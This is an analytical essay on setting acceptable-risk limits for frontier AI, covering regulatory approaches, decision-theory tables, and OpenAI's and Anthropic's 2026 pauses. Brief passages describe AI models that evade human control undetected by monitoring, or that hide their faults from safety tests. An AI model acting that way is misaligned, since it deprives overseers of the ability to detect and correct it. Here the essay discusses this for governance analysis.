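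Under ALARP, an operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a filter would prevent an expected 0.4 deaths over a plant's lifetime, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £800,000, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a filter costing £3 million. But if the regulator treats only costs above ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the operator must buy the filter. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call the principle vague and blame it for excessive caution. In this example, the outcome depends on the regulator's choice of ten.

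American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, which suggested a target of one accident per ten million hours for all such faults together. Regulators assumed that about 100 kinds of fault could bring down an aircraft, so they allowed each kind one per billion hours.

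AI regulators have no record of accidents to start from and no list of 100 faults to divide the total risk between. They could copy a number from another industry, but those numbers vary widely. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

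A limit also needs a unit. Nuclear regulators use reactor-years and aviation regulators use flight-hours, but an AI limit could apply to each model, each developer or the whole industry. Suppose the limit for each model is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and developers release 40 models a year that each reach this limit and stay in use for one year. The total risk is then about 0.4% a year, which gives about a one in three chance of at least one catastrophe over a century.

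Marginal risk creates a similar problem. If each release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available, twenty successive releases could comply and still raise the total by two points. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers also include the models they expect from rivals in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the situation has really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. These conditions make it less likely that the requirements will weaken unnoticed, but a rival's behaviour could still weaken them.

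ALARP may transfer to AI better than the numerical limits do. To decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, an assessor has to estimate how much risk it removes, which is often easier than estimating the total risk. But in nuclear power, ALARP applies only once an operator has shown that the risk is below the upper limit. An AI developer that adopted ALARP alone could install every practicable safeguard and still pose an intolerable risk.

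### What the law requires

Developers who sign the European Commission's code of practice must model and estimate each systemic risk and justify the criteria they use to decide whether it is acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, but the EU's AI Office can challenge them. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. If a developer decides that a risk is unacceptable, it must act, for example by withholding the model.

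California's SB 53 also lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because a developer can be penalized for ignoring its own threshold but not for setting a lenient one, the law gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague.

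New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could eventually have decided what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the Act close to California's law, though with faster reporting of incidents. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish frameworks but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

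OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the European code and SB 53, shows how one developer uses this freedom. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; and loss of control. It has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation. A model in the top tier for cyberattack can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It judges this by reviewing the tiers, the safeguards and a safety margin, but does not state a maximum probability of harm. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which would help an auditor spot an outdated decision.

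The tiers for loss of control are the hardest to apply. OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A model in the top tier is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control. A developer relying on that monitoring might not notice that a model had reached the tier.

### Proposals to take the decision away from developers

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of British MPs identified ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards. The first gap listed in its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found that companies apply different thresholds and judge for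 themselves whether they have met them.

Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The government's AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training and tests as well as block releases. The committee also argues that companies and the public are entitled to know who set each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

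This division would stop the people who measure a risk from also deciding whether to tolerate it, but it would not improve the measurements. If a minister set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the institute could not verify it with any current test, so the regulator would probably have to use capability thresholds instead. Still, the minister would have stated the aim, and Parliament could ask whether the thresholds served it.

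The recommendations are not law. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails of his own, none of which defines how much risk is acceptable. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* lists them as human control, transparency, independent oversight and keeping the technology from "bad actors".

In California, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown of an AI system they deem dangerous if its developer refuses to act (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists all the recommendations). The panel also recommended that the state set safety standards. Legislators would have to turn these ideas into bills.

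Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for binding limits. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified government agency to set capability thresholds and wants regulators to block any training or release that poses an unacceptable risk, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. He has in mind the American counterpart of Britain's institute. The American agency receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, so it might struggle to challenge a developer's figures.

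### A decision with numbers

Whoever decides needs a rule for acting on uncertain estimates. In the following example, a developer must choose whether to continue with a system or pause. The units are arbitrary.

| | System is safe | System is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −1,000 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected value of continuing is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 10 − 1,010*p*. Pausing is worth 0, so continuing is better only if *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 1%.

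Experts' estimates fall on both sides of that line. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. If these were estimates of *p*, the value of continuing would be 8.8 using the sceptics' figure and −192 using the concerned group's. The estimates covered all AI until 2100, so the risk from a single decision should be lower, but there is no reason to think people would disagree less about it.

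The 1% break-even risk also depends on the payoffs. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000, it would be about 0.01%. If the gain were 100 instead of 10, it would be about 9%. Two people who agreed on the probability of catastrophe could therefore reach opposite decisions because one valued future generations, or faster medical progress, more.

Minimax regret is a decision rule for people who do not trust any estimate of the probabilities. It picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the same circumstances. Pausing has a regret of 10 if the system is safe, and continuing has a regret of 1,000 if it is not, so under this rule the developer pauses.

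Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it would give the same answer if everyone agreed that the risk was one in a trillion. Few people would give up a large benefit to avoid a risk that small. The rule is more reasonable when the evidence cannot exclude a substantial risk, as with frontier AI. But the decision then depends on judging that the risk might be substantial, which is already a rough statement about probability.

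### When a rival goes ahead anyway

Developers often reply that pausing achieves nothing if a competitor continues. Suppose the danger lies in the technology itself, so the developer's system and its rival's are either both safe or both unsafe. If the rival goes ahead, pausing yields 0 if the technology is safe and −1,000 if it is unsafe, while continuing yields 10 if it is safe and the same −1,000 if it is unsafe. Continuing is never worse, so it is the better choice under both expected value and minimax regret, however high the risk.

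The rival can reason in the same way. If *p* is 5% and both continue, each can expect −40.5. If one pauses alone, it can expect −50, so neither wants to stop first. Both would get 0 if they stopped together, so a limit that binds both companies would leave each better off. OpenAI made a version of this argument on 30 November, when it proposed industry-wide limits on AI capabilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

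The case for continuing weakens if each company's system can fail on its own. Suppose the rival's system causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, independently of the developer's, and that a second catastrophe would add no further harm. The advantage of continuing over pausing is then (1 − *r*) × (10 − 1,010*p*). Since 1 − *r* is positive unless the rival is certain to cause a catastrophe, continuing is still better only if *p* is below about 1%. A reckless rival therefore makes the world more dangerous but does not justify the developer taking more risk.

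The developer's choice may also change the rival's behaviour. Suppose the developer's own risk is 2% and the rival's is 10%. Pausing is worth −100. If continuing lets the developer spread better safety practices that cut the rival's risk to 5%, continuing is worth about −60 and is the better choice. If continuing instead makes the rival hurry and raises its risk to 12%, continuing is worth about −129.

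Anthropic's strategy depends on the more hopeful version, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that job candidates who choose Anthropic for its safety practices can push other companies to adopt them. But he argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also makes others race, and that its standards are too low to make the tradeoff worthwhile. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

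### Options that do well under many models

So far we have assumed that the developer has only two options and that the risk is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on what developers do. A developer could, for instance, delay the system and test it further.

Robust decision-making favors an option that does tolerably well in most models of the future over one that is best in a single model and disastrous in others. Analysts test each option against many models, including pessimistic ones, to find the conditions under which it goes badly, and then try to improve it.

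Suppose that further tests cost 1 unit, that safe systems always pass them, and that the developer cancels any system that fails. The table gives the expected value of each option if the tests catch 90% of unsafe systems and if they catch only 50%.

| Option | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 3% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue now | 9.0 | −0.1 | −20 | −192 |
| Test first, 90% caught | 8.9 | 7.9 | 5.7 | −13 |
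| Test first, 50% caught | 8.5 | 3.9 | −6.3 | −93 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing first has almost no downside if the sceptics are right, and with good tests it remains worthwhile until the risk reaches about 8%. It leads to bad outcomes when the risk is high and the tests are poor. Those two conditions may well occur together, since an AI that can hide its faults is both more dangerous and harder to test. The analysts might therefore add a safeguard that works even if the AI hides its faults, such as limiting its access to other systems, and rerun their models.

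The method still requires judgement. An analyst who left out the 20% column would recommend testing first with few reservations, and one who insisted on avoiding any large expected loss would recommend a pause. But developers who use the method have to show which futures they considered, and outsiders can propose others.

### Precaution and the cost of delay

The precautionary principle is an older answer to the same uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A stronger version of the principle forbids an activity until its promoters show that it is safe.

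The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions, because every option carries some risk of serious harm. For example, a ban on a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and argues that not building AI would deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He also calls building it too fast "reckless".

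An assessor can compare the deaths that a delay would cause with the deaths it would prevent. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would delay medical advances that save 100,000 lives, and that the catastrophe in question would kill a billion people. The delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. That reduction is small compared with the risks that many experts describe, so the harm from delaying medical advances does not rule out delay. But if the developer made no progress on safety during that year, or a less careful rival took the lead, the 100,000 lives would be lost without any reduction in risk.

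Supporters of precaution also point out that society can usually gain a postponed benefit later, but cannot recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. This is a strong reason to give the worst outcomes extra weight. Delay also does irreversible harm, however, because some people die waiting for a cure.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose assessors think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the developer must act unless it can rule this out with 95% confidence, it has to act. On the same evidence, it would not have to act under a rule that requires action only once somebody has shown with 95% confidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

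In 2026, OpenAI took the cautious approach to its model Astra, accepting the burden of extra controls before it was sure they were necessary. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It classed the model as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

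Two days after classing Astra as Critical, OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers, but only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if OpenAI is satisfied that its safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. An internal group advises on this, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation. OpenAI placed the burden of proof on showing safety when it assessed what the model could do, but that strictness offers limited protection if OpenAI is lenient when it judges its own safeguards.

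But OpenAI's next decision, on 28 September, was to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. Tom Duff Gordon, one of OpenAI's policy executives, later told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered the decision as evidence that the company takes safety seriously.

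This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release. In the same month, it also paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. But OpenAI alone decided how much refusal would have been enough. If it had required less, nobody would have had the power under British law to stop the release. The MPs want to close that gap.

In February, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

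That argument is sound if a rival's system would be just as dangerous and a pause would change nobody else's behaviour. But the commitment to pause applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead, and in November Amodei remarked that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the commitment will seldom apply. It would also lapse when competition was closest and the pressure to cut corners was greatest.

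OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic followed on 30 November, so the title of Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), was premature. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

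Amodei called six weeks substantial because he thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic was giving up between about an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem alarmed. One day's trading is weak evidence about the long-term cost of a delay, but it does not support the view that investors will always punish caution.

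The delay did not reverse the burden of proof. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The strong precautionary principle would instead require Anthropic to wait until it had shown that AI could be built safely. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small.

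Anthropic's voluntary measures are also weaker than the law it supports. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. A company that fears falling behind its rivals has an obvious reason to reject a longer wait unless they must wait too. But Diario TI reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's current measures as experiments, so the company could shorten even the 14-day wait if no law is passed.
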